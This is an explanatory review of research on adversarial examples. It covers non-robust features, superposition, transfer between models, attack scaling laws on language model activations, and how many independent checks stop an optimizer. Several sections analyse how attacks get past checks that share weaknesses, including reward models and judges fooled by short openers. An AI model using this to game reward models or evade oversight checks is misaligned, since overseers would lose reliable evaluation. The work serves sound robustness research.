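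The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to learn from. For each training image, the researchers chose a new label, perturbed the image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5 to make a standard network give that label, and recorded the new label as correct. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. To a person, nearly every image in the resulting training set looked mislabelled.

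When the labels were random, a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. On larger photographs from ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes, the score was 87.9%.

In a harder version, every image received the label of the next class in the list, so all dogs were labeled "frog". The visible features were now misleading, because a network that learned what dogs look like would call every test dog a frog. The new network still gave the true label for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When the perturbations came from a robust network instead, the new network gave the true label for only 5.8% of images and the shifted label for 65.5%. A standard network's perturbations thus contain information about the real classes, which a new network can learn even when the visible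 features are misleading.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

Several researchers published objections together in August 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, examined the version with random labels. An attack that pushes a picture towards "cat" may make it look very slightly more like a cat, and a network can learn from that change if it recurs across the training set. Goh attributes at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to this leakage. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the version with shifted labels guards against leakage, because its robust features strongly indicate the wrong class. This answers the objection for the 43.7% accuracy with shifted labels, but leakage still partly explains the higher scores with random labels.

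*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary images by training on unaltered images that are all mislabelled. On this view, the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues is one case of a model learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this. If a moderately accurate model calls green pictures "frogs", a new model trained on its mistakes learns that green suggests frogs, which is often true. They argue that a model could not learn from adversarial errors in the same way unless those errors also relied on patterns that predict the label.

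Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised a more serious difficulty by constructing adversarial examples that carry no usable feature. The attack pushed an image towards a chosen wrong label on one network while keeping ten other networks, trained from different random starts, on the correct label. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it fooled the target network 99.3% of the time, about as often as a standard attack. A freshly trained network gave the chosen label to only 1.7% of these images, compared with 82.5% for the standard attack. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, those last two figures were 0.8% and 52.1%.

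Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on the standard ℓ2 perturbations gave the true label for 33.2% of ordinary test images. A network trained on the new perturbations gave the true label for 2.8% and the shifted label for 70.8%, so it had learned from the visible content of the images rather than from the perturbations.

Nakkiran also described a task in which the data have no fragile direction. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.9. A network trained on 10,000 such images until it memorized the wrong labels failed on almost every test image under a perturbation of 0.01. Stopping the training after one pass through the data produced a robust network. The weakness came from fitting the wrong labels, which better training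 could prevent.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had only ever meant to attribute some adversarial examples to useful features. They claim that fixing ordinary defects in models will therefore not remove every adversarial example. Their position is weaker than the paper's title suggests, and the evidence supports it.

The definition of non-robust features is less secure. Nakkiran objects that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. In a related construction, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) adds a fragile pattern that predicts nothing to a useful robust feature, and the combination counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but point out that such features could not produce their results. An attack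 would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on shifted labels would learn to connect the robust part with the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features extracted from supervised models are useful.

### Interference between stored features

The feature account describes patterns in the data but not how a network represents them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples in that representation. Interpretability researchers often treat a layer's activity as a sum of directions, one for each feature, with each direction multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. If most features are absent from most inputs, though, the layer can store many more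 features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which a feature that is present also slightly raises or lowers the readings of the features it overlaps with.

Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, with directions of length 1 spread as evenly as possible. The typical overlap between two directions (their dot product) is then about 0.2. If one other feature is present at a strength of 0.1, it shifts the target feature's reading by about 0.02, which the network can suppress by treating small readings as zero. An attacker can instead spread a perturbation of the same total length over all 99 other features, about 0.01 each, choosing every sign so that the effects add up. That shifts the target's reading by 0.2, ten times as much, and twice the shift from applying the whole perturbation to the target feature. Errors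 in one layer also pass to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again. This would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise, since they alter many features that are connected to the target only because their stored directions overlap.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. The network is simple enough that they could measure superposition exactly, as the number of features stored per dimension. They could also control it, because the network stores more features when each one occurs less often.

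Gorton and Lewis trained 30 such networks on data in which each feature's chance of being present ranged from 100% down to 10%. They attacked each network with ℓ2 perturbations 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features had settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how often features occur also changes the test data, but they argue that this should make networks trained on sparser data look more robust, the opposite of what they found.

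They then intervened in the other direction by training the networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, adversarial training reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was twice as high in a standard network as in a robust one. But robust networks were often harder to attack than their superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

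The evidence from a real network, the 18-layer image classifier ResNet18, is less direct because nobody can yet adjust superposition in such a network or count its features. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that approximately rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a long list of learned features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of adversarially trained versions of ResNet18 more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that a strong attack increased the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, a factor of 2.8, compared with factors of about 1.1 to 1.4 earlier in the network.

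Interference predicts the rise in active features, but the rise doesn't show that interference caused the errors. Better reconstruction is also ambiguous, because a robust network that had learned fewer features would be easier to reconstruct even if none of them had ever overlapped. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that other causes may contribute and that they can't estimate how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

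### Predicting the perturbation

A stronger test is to predict the perturbation itself. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did so for a task in which each input lists evidence for several classes and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network first compresses the input x into a smaller hidden layer, Wx, and then scores each class by how well the hidden layer matches that class's direction. If w_s and w_t are the directions of the current class and the attacker's target, the perturbation that most increases the target's lead is

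δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The formula gives the amount to change each piece of evidence, including evidence for classes that are neither source nor target. Perturbations found by an ordinary attack matched it closely, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, about 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example because any change big enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

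Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. They compared the overlaps between class directions with the effect of each attack on classes other than the source and target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they had ten. Attacks still succeeded in ten dimensions, so overlap between the classes in the final layer can't fully explain their success. The tightest compression also lowered accuracy on clean images from 89.3% to 58.7%. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and that an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

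### Dropping fragile features

The two accounts may describe parts of the same process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to store. Elimadi tested this on the same toy network of 100 features and 20 hidden units, but labelled 30 features robust and 70 non-robust in advance. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of sparsity. Standard training kept all 100 features at the two sparsest levels.

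The match is exact, but the design made it likely. Elimadi multiplied the robust features by 6 and the non-robust ones by 0.2, a ratio of 30 to 1. The attack could change an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length, roughly five to seven times the largest value a non-robust feature could take. The network was scored on squared error, so ignoring a non-robust feature added only about 1/900 as much error as ignoring a robust one. The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but real non-robust features might be useful enough for a network to keep, or might differ from robust ones in something other than size. Some superposition also remained, because the network still represented 30 features in 20 dimensions.

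### Single-purpose neurons

In autumn 2026, new studies of individual neurons cast doubt on the idea of superposition. Much of its support had come from neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. He attributed the hard-to-interpret late layers of InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak interpretability tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimated that about 90% of neurons in a modern language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately.

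*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to that essay, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to summarize. One of its co-authors, Owen Lewis, had co-written the superposition paper a year earlier. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons in language models and what those neurons add to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

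These findings weaken one version of the superposition account, in which a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into them arbitrarily. They also weaken the ResNet18 evidence, because sparse autoencoders are designed to separate superposed features, and their error is a poorer measure of superposition if the neurons never mixed unrelated concepts.

They don't rule out interference as a cause of adversarial examples, because superposition concerns overlapping directions, and directions can overlap even if each neuron has only one job. In a transformer, the neurons of every layer add their outputs to a shared list of numbers. Stevinson and colleagues point out that this list has 4,096 entries in the language model Llama 3 8B, which must choose among more than 128,000 words and word fragments. ResNet18 likewise distinguishes 1,000 classes using 512 numbers. Giving each neuron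 only one job doesn't add numbers in either place, so some directions there have to overlap.

The other reason is that the neuron studies describe typical behaviour, whereas an attacker looks for exceptions. The superposition account also predicts little interference on ordinary inputs. One of Shone and Dunlap's own examples shows how a single-purpose neuron could still be open to attack. The neuron's output has one meaning, which is to add the name "John", but two unrelated subjects can trigger it: the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel.

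An attacker could also combine small contributions from many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. It is unknown whether this makes larger models easier to attack. A direct test would compare attacks on networks of similar size and accuracy whose neurons differ in how cleanly they separate concepts.

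This dispute has little effect on the account of Ilyas and colleagues, because a neuron with a single, clearly defined function can still respond to a fragile pattern.

### Why one perturbation fools several models

An adversarial example transfers when a perturbation computed for one model also fools another. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the data the models share. If a fragile pattern predicts the label throughout a dataset, networks trained on different samples of it are likely to learn that pattern, and reversing it will mislead them all. To test this, they trained five other architectures on the images with shifted labels that they had made by attacking one network. The architectures that learned most from these perturbations were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since new networks could neither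 learn from them nor be easily fooled by them.

Interference offers a more detailed explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of small networks from different random starts and varied which features tended to occur together. When the features were unrelated, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the features in pairs raised the transfer rate to 33%. When the data linked all the features in a fixed order, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. Photographs have strong regularities of this kind. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the pattern of overlaps between classes correlated at 0.80 to 0.99 across random starts.

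Adding similar models as checks defends well against attacks on one network's accidental flaws but poorly against attacks on fragile patterns in the models' common training data. Suppose a second classifier is right 95% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over nine wrong labels. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first classifier's, it would give an attacker's chosen label about once in 180 attempts. In Nakkiran's ℓ2 test, a fresh network gave the attacker's label 82.5% of the time under standard attacks, so it would have stopped fewer than one in five. It would have stopped about 98% of perturbations built on one network's private defects.

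The standard attacks in that test were not aimed at the second network. An optimizer that does search for candidates every check accepts will tend to exploit whatever the checks have in common, because the other checks reject exploits that depend on a defect in only one model. Reward models trained on the same human ratings could share weaknesses in the same way. Zhao and colleagues' finding that short openers fooled several different judges is consistent with this, although their experiments didn't identify the cause.

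Changing the random start or the architecture does little to stop models from sharing fragile features if the training data still favour them. Stevinson and colleagues cite earlier work in which making networks learn less correlated features reduced the transfer of adversarial examples. Adversarial training instead discourages models from using fragile features at all. In Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it lowered ordinary accuracy by about four percentage points, so a check that is harder to exploit may also reject more good candidates.

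## The view that attackers control more dimensions than the task pins down

A network that classifies CIFAR-10's small photographs chooses one of ten labels, which takes about 3.3 bits of information. Each photograph has 3,072 values of 8 bits, or 24,576 bits. Some researchers see this imbalance as the cause of adversarial examples. Requiring a wrong label constrains an image very little, so an attacker who controls every pixel can use the thousands of spare values to keep each change tiny. If this view is right, every extra constraint on the output, such as another check, should leave the attacker less freedom.

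### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early version of the argument, called the linear explanation, in 2014. Tanay and Griffin dispute it in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), though they say most of the field accepted it by then.

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the input values, and the sign of the score decides the label. With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the most effective attack moves every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then moves by

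ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n

where w₁ to wₙ are the weights, n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. A larger image leaves the ℓ∞ budget ε unchanged but adds terms to the sum.

Suppose a classifier scores an image of 150,528 values using weights that are all 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one value from its minimum to its maximum moves the score by 0.01. Changing every value by 0.007, the step that fooled GoogLeNet, moves the score by 10.5 if each change has the same sign as its weight. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by 0.027, nearly 400 times less. On a 784-value image of a handwritten digit, weights and steps of the same size move the score by at most 0.055.

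Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits attacked with an ε of 0.25, though people can still read the attacked digits. They also found that training with random noise protected a network much less than training on attacked digits. The network originally misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Training on attacked digits cut this to 17.9%, while training on digits with random noise of the same maximum size left it between 86% and 91%.

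Extra coordinates don't always help an attacker. If digits are enlarged so that each pixel becomes four identical ones, as in Shafahi and colleagues' work, a classifier can divide each weight by four, which leaves the sum of the absolute weights and the required ε unchanged. Extra coordinates help only if their weights are large enough to make the attack's effect grow faster than the classifier's ordinary scores, as may have happened in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' higher-resolution tests.

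However, real networks are not linear. Many consist of exactly linear pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its attacked version lie on different pieces, although a strict reading of the linear explanation would put them on the same one. It also reports that a line towards the attacked image crosses more creases than a line in a random direction. An attack that takes many small steps, recalculating the best direction each time, works better than a single large step, which would not happen if the network were linear along the way. Tanay and Griffin instead propose that the boundary between classes tilts until it lies close to the data, in directions where the data hardly vary.

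These objections refute the strict reading but not the weaker claim that many small contributions add up. A path can cross many creases and still climb at a fairly steady rate if the slope changes little at each one. The weaker claim predicts how an attack loses strength as the attacker controls fewer coordinates, and researchers have measured this.

### Directions that lead to an error

One way to measure an attacker's surplus dimensions is to count the different directions in which a small step causes an error. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues looked for as many of these directions as possible around each image, all at right angles to one another so that none overlapped.

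Their method rests on a short calculation. Suppose a step of length L is just enough to change the label when taken in the steepest direction, where the network's error rises fastest. If the network is roughly linear over the distance involved, an attacker with a budget of ε can also change the label by moving in any direction at least L/ε as steep. At most (ε/L)² of these directions, rounded down, can be at right angles to each other, or the number of input values if that is smaller. A budget of five times L therefore allows up to 25 directions. The count depends mainly on how large the budget is relative to L, and the size of the image only sets a ceiling.

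On handwritten digits with an ℓ2 budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions per image in one network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. Each image has 784 values, so 44 directions is about 6% of the maximum. The budget is large, since spreading it evenly changes each value by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easy to see.

A second network acted as a partial check. Of the 44 directions, 25 also fooled a deeper network trained on the same task. For a pair of convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, an average of 15 directions fooled the first network and about two of those also fooled the second. But random perturbations from the space the directions span still misled the second convolutional network 63% of the time. Combined directions can succeed where single ones fail because their small effects on the error add up. Counting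 only the single directions that get past a check can therefore overstate the check's strength.

### Controlling part of the input

The experiments in which Godfrey and colleagues restricted the attacker also test the input side of the counting account. The success of an attack depended almost entirely on one quantity:

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q)

Here dim X is the number of input values and dim V is the number of dimensions the attacker controls. The exponent depends on the norm that sets the budget. For an ℓp norm, q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, so q is 2 for the ℓ2 norm and 1 for the ℓ∞ norm.

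The formula follows from the linear classifier above. The size of the smallest perturbation that brings an input to the boundary equals the input's score divided by the ℓq norm of the weights the attacker can use. For an ℓ∞ budget, that norm is the sum of the absolute weights. A random tenth of the coordinates contains on average a tenth of that sum, so the attacker needs ten times the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A random tenth of the coordinates contains on average a tenth of the sum of squares, so the norm falls to about 0.32 of its full value and the attacker needs about 3.2 times the budget.

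An attacker who controls 1% of the coordinates needs 10 times the ℓ2 budget, or 100 times the ℓ∞ budget, of one who controls them all. Both figures describe the same change. On an image of 150,528 values, an ℓ2 budget of 1 spread evenly over all of them changes each value by 0.0026. A budget of 10 spread evenly over 1,505 values changes each by 0.26, 100 times as much. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.007 likewise becomes 0.7, and many pixels can't move that far without leaving their range.

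Godfrey and colleagues tested the formula on three networks of increasing size, trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They plotted attack success against the budget for different values of dim V, then rescaled the budgets by the formula. The curves nearly coincided. This strongly supports the weaker version of the linear explanation, because a model with no creases correctly predicted how real networks respond.

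The result also helps distinguish the counting account from the geometric one. In the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues, the corresponding formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions the attacker controls, for either norm. Godfrey and colleagues don't call this a contradiction, since the theorem gives only a bound and wasn't meant to predict success rates.

The formula does not hold for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget does best to change only the coordinate with the largest weight, so the result depends on whether the attacker controls that coordinate. The experiments also chose the coordinates or directions at random. An attacker who can pick the most sensitive 1% should need a smaller increase in budget than the formula gives, and a defender who knows which coordinates are sensitive could protect those first.

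### An exchange rate for language models

Image classifiers have few outputs, so it is hard to use them to study what happens as an attacker demands more of the output. Language models are better suited to this because an attacker can demand a continuation of any length. A language model first turns each input token into a list of numbers called activations. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) let the attacker change the activations of the first few tokens and used a sequence of randomly chosen tokens as the target output. An earlier version, *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, appeared in December 2023.

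For each number of controlled input tokens, Fort measured how long the target could be before the success rate fell to 50%. The results follow a simple rule:

t = κ · f · a / n

Here t is the length of the target, a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls, and f is the fraction of each token's activations that the attacker controls. n is the number of different texts the same perturbation must work on, each with its own target. The constant κ is the number of output tokens the attacker can control for each input token under their control.

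In Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, an attacker who controlled one input token could reach a target length of 124 tokens. Controlling two input tokens gave 262, four gave 511 and eight gave 910, so the growth was close to linear. When a single perturbation had to work on two texts, the length for each fell to 71, then to 34 with four texts and 17 with eight. The total over all the texts stayed between 124 and 141 tokens, so the attacker had a roughly fixed amount of control to divide among them.

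To compare models, Fort measures both the attacker's input and the model's output in bits. Suppose the attacker controls one token's activations, which are 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits in total. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits. If each input bit could fix one output bit, the attacker could dictate 8,192 / 15.6, or about 525 tokens. No method could produce every possible longer sequence, since there would be more sequences than inputs. Fort defines attack resistance as the number of input bits the attacker needs to control to fix one output bit. At a resistance of 20, the attacker could dictate only about 26 tokens. For Pythia-70M, which has activations of this size, Fort measured 24 tokens and a resistance of 21.7.

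An activation and a token each hold about 16 bits in these models, so the resistance is also roughly the number of activations needed to control one output token. Fort gives the range as 16 to 25, and the five Pythia models lie between 15.0 and 25.0. The other three models were harder to control, at 26.8 (Phi-1.5), 28.9 and 49.0 (Phi-1). Phi-1.5 and Phi-1 have the same number of parameters and activations per token, so the number of dimensions can't explain why Phi-1 is almost twice as resistant.

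Fort also tried replacing whole input tokens in Pythia-70M, which gives an attacker far fewer options. It took about eight input tokens to control one output token, a resistance of about 8. Based on the number of bits alone, Fort's theory predicts that replacing a token has about 0.2% of the effect of controlling its activations. The measured figure was 0.5%, which is close for such a crude calculation.

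The exchange rate is less precise than it looks. A network may not use all 16 bits of an activation, in which case the true resistance is lower. Fort also set no limit on the size of the changes, so the results show how many outputs an attacker can reach but not whether small perturbations can reach them. This makes the results closer to reward exploits than to adversarial images.

### Newer models and longer texts

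Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, ran a closely related test on models including the 2024 Llama 3 family. They placed one extra vector (a list of numbers) before the input of an unmodified language model and fitted it to make the model reproduce a given text. They measured how many bits the vector supplied. A token that the model already gives a probability of one in eight needs three bits, and a token it is already certain of needs none.

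The table compares the two studies. The last column shows the size of the vector, at 16 bits per number, divided by the number of bits it supplied for texts made of random words.

| Model | Numbers in one vector | Resistance, Fort | Bits supplied, Kuratov and colleagues | Input bits per bit supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 501 | 24.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 15.0 | 630 | 26.0 |
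| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 16.3 | 1,108 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | not tested | 2,265 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | not tested | 3,383 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | not tested | 4,541 | 14.4 |

Within the Llama family the rate hardly changes, so doubling the length of the vector roughly doubles the control it gives, as the counting account predicts. But a vector of the same length gives twice as much control over Llama-3.2-1B as over Pythia-1.4B, so the rate depends on the model. Both studies found that Pythia-2.8B is less controllable than Pythia-1.4B, even though its vectors are longer. The last column isn't directly comparable with Fort's figures, because Fort counted every target token at its full 15.6 bits and accepted a 50% success rate, while Kuratov and colleagues required 99% of tokens to be right.

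Bits are a better unit than tokens because an attacker doesn't have to supply any information to get output the model would have produced anyway. Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens from a novel but only 792 tokens of random words, although the vector supplied a similar number of bits in both cases, 4,866 and 4,541. The passage from the novel was longer because the model could predict much of it unaided.

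Other work finds similar capacity by different methods. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, used two fitted vectors to obtain hundreds of correct tokens in a single pass through a model. *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs* (2026) gives a theory of how many target tokens a model can store per internal direction, and compares it with models fine-tuned to recite stories of 600 tokens. In this theory, as in Fort's formula, the limit falls only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. As the number of targets approaches the limit, the margin by which the correct tokens outscore the others shrinks smoothly to zero, which is a more detailed version of the prediction that more demands leave less room.

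### Checks as demands on the output

A check also constrains the output, and we can measure how much in bits. Passing a check that accepts half of all candidates takes one bit of control, and passing one that accepts one in a thousand takes about ten. At the resistance Fort measured for Pythia-70M, one token's activations control about 378 bits of output. By this count, using up the attacker's control would take about 378 independent checks that each accept half of the candidates, or 38 that each accept one in a thousand. Stopping an attacker with twice as many dimensions would take twice as many checks.

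This is only a rough guide, since nobody has shown that the exchange rate for tokens also holds for checks. It also assumes that the checks don't overlap. For randomly placed constraints, there are exact results on how many it takes to leave an attacker no room.

A limit on the size of the perturbation makes checks more effective. Suppose k checks are linear scores along orthogonal directions, and the attacker has to raise every score by the same amount. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that works is √k times as long as the one needed for a single check. A hundred such checks would require a perturbation ten times as long, so an attacker with a fixed limit could fail long before running out of dimensions.

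### Why people are hard to fool

The imbalance between inputs and outputs can't be enough on its own to cause adversarial examples, because people have it too. The human eye has more than a hundred million light receptors, and the word "cat" carries no more information when a person says it than when a network outputs it. Yet the perturbations that fool networks generally don't fool people, so some other difference between people and networks must matter.

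Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that the difference lies in how much each class accepts. For a given network and class, they consider the set of all images that the network puts in the class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and altering it until the network was confident enough. They then estimated the set's dimension with the participation ratio, which is

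(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … )

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their main directions. If the samples vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 50.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. On ImageNet, the figures were over 130,000 and about 20. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, had as large a set of matching images for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

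Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the sets of images that the networks accepted had fewer dimensions as robustness rose, falling to about 250 in the most robust networks. In the classes with the lowest dimensions (between 80 and 140 for one network), the altered noise sometimes turned into a recognizable horse, dog or deer.

On this view, the counting account should instead measure the attacker's surplus as the number of directions in which a candidate can vary and still pass. A network and a person may both answer with a single word, but the network accepts a set of 3,060 dimensions out of 3,072, which constrains very little about the image, while the person accepts a set of only about 20, which constrains nearly everything. One check that accepts such a narrow set could therefore constrain a candidate as much as many broader checks.

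The evidence for this explanation has gaps. Salvatore and colleagues used ordinary photographs as a substitute for measuring which images people accept. People still recognize a cat when faint noise is added in any direction, so they accept a wider range of images than ordinary photographs, though perhaps only slightly wider in most directions.

The sampling method could also produce part of the correlation. Each sample starts as random noise, which varies equally in every direction. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change, so the samples it accepts are still almost as varied as the original noise. High dimension would then be a sign of fragility rather than its cause. Salvatore and colleagues link the two with a simple model, but it doesn't establish which explanation is right. The model treats the accepted set as a filled ellipsoid. Even with all 3,072 dimensions, that ellipsoid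 lies about 7 units from a random image, while the largest perturbation within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is 1.7 units long. In their measurements on real networks, the distance falls towards zero as the dimension rises, but those measurements come from the same sampling procedure.

A direct test would train networks to accept lower-dimensional sets and see whether this made them more robust. None of the 18 networks was trained with that goal. The test would also show whether a network can learn to accept such a narrow set without rejecting many of the images it should recognize.

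## The case that independent checks compound

A developer who can't build one very narrow check can use many broad ones. If the checks fail independently, each new one multiplies the share of bad candidates that get through by a number below 1, so a few mediocre checks can stop an enormous random search. An optimizer that can calculate a passing candidate is harder to stop. In the best-understood model, the number of checks needed to stop it grows in proportion to its degrees of freedom.

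### Multiplying the error rates

Suppose each check wrongly accepts a share p of bad candidates. If the checks are independent, n of them all accept a share pⁿ, and an optimizer that samples K bad candidates at random can expect to find K·pⁿ exploits. This expected number drops below one when

n > log K / log(1/p)

With p = 0.1, each check divides the expected number of exploits by ten. Six checks bring that number down to one for a search of a million candidates, and twelve do so for a trillion, so a search a million times as large needs only twice as many checks.

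When the expected number of exploits is one, the chance of at least one is still about 63%, so a developer would want a margin. Three more checks cut that chance to about 0.1% in both cases, for a total of nine against a million tries and fifteen against a trillion.

The same rule holds for weaker checks, though it takes more of them. The table gives the number of checks needed to bring the expected number of exploits down to about one.

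| Share of bad candidates each check accepts | Against a million tries | Against a trillion tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 6 |
| 10% | 6 | 12 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 132 | 263 |

Adding a check also creates less work for the developer than for the optimizer. If the checks run in sequence and stop at the first rejection, a bad candidate with a p = 0.1 chance of passing each check goes through only about 1.11 checks on average, however many there are. Each extra check means the optimizer needs ten times as many tries.

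The main drawback of adding checks is that they reject more good candidates. If each check independently rejects 1% of good candidates, twelve checks reject 11% of them and 263 checks reject 93%. A few strong checks are therefore much better than many weak ones.

This argument assumes that the optimizer picks candidates at random. Choosing the best of a million random candidates gives about 20 bits of control over the result. Fort's measurements imply that an attacker who adjusts the activations of a single token in Pythia-70M controls about 378 bits of output. A random search would need about 10¹¹⁴ tries to match that. The product rule limits how often random candidates pass, but it doesn't rule out a passing candidate that a better search could find.

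### Whether any passing direction remains

A simple model separates the two questions. An optimizer changes a starting candidate, and each possible change is a direction in a d-dimensional space. Each check computes a score and accepts the change if the score goes up. If the score varies smoothly, then for small changes it rises on one side of a flat boundary through the starting point and falls on the other, so the check accepts a half-space, which contains half of all directions. Suppose also that every direction is harmful, so that any direction all the checks accept is an exploit.

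If the half-spaces are random, n of them together accept an average share of 2⁻ⁿ of all directions, just as the product rule predicts for p = 1/2. The probability that they share any direction at all is a different number, which James Wendel worked out in 1962. In the form that Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, give, it is

2^(−(n−1)) × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

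where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from a. If there are no more checks than dimensions, the bracket includes every possible choice and the probability is 1.

*From bocce to positivity* (2014) explains the proof, which counts regions. The flat boundaries of the n checks cut the space into regions, and each region corresponds to choosing one side of every boundary. There are 2ⁿ ways to choose sides, but some choices correspond to no region. In two dimensions, three lines through a point make six regions, but there are eight ways to choose sides, so three random half-planes share a direction with probability 6/8.

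To count the regions in higher dimensions, one can add the boundaries one at a time. A new boundary splits every region it passes through and leaves the others whole. The number of regions it splits equals the number of pieces into which the old boundaries cut the new one, which has one dimension fewer. If R(n, d) is the number of regions, then

R(n + 1, d) = R(n, d) + R(n, d − 1)

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) describes this step as Thomas Cover first used it. Repeating the step gives Wendel's sum. *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) puts the probability in a form that is easier to use, as the chance that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads.

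The table applies the formula to an optimizer with ten dimensions.

| Checks | Average share of directions that pass | Chance that any direction passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 100% |
| 15 | 1 in 33,000 | 91% |
| 20 | 1 in 1 million | 50% |
| 30 | 1 in 1 billion | 3% |
| 40 | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.05% |

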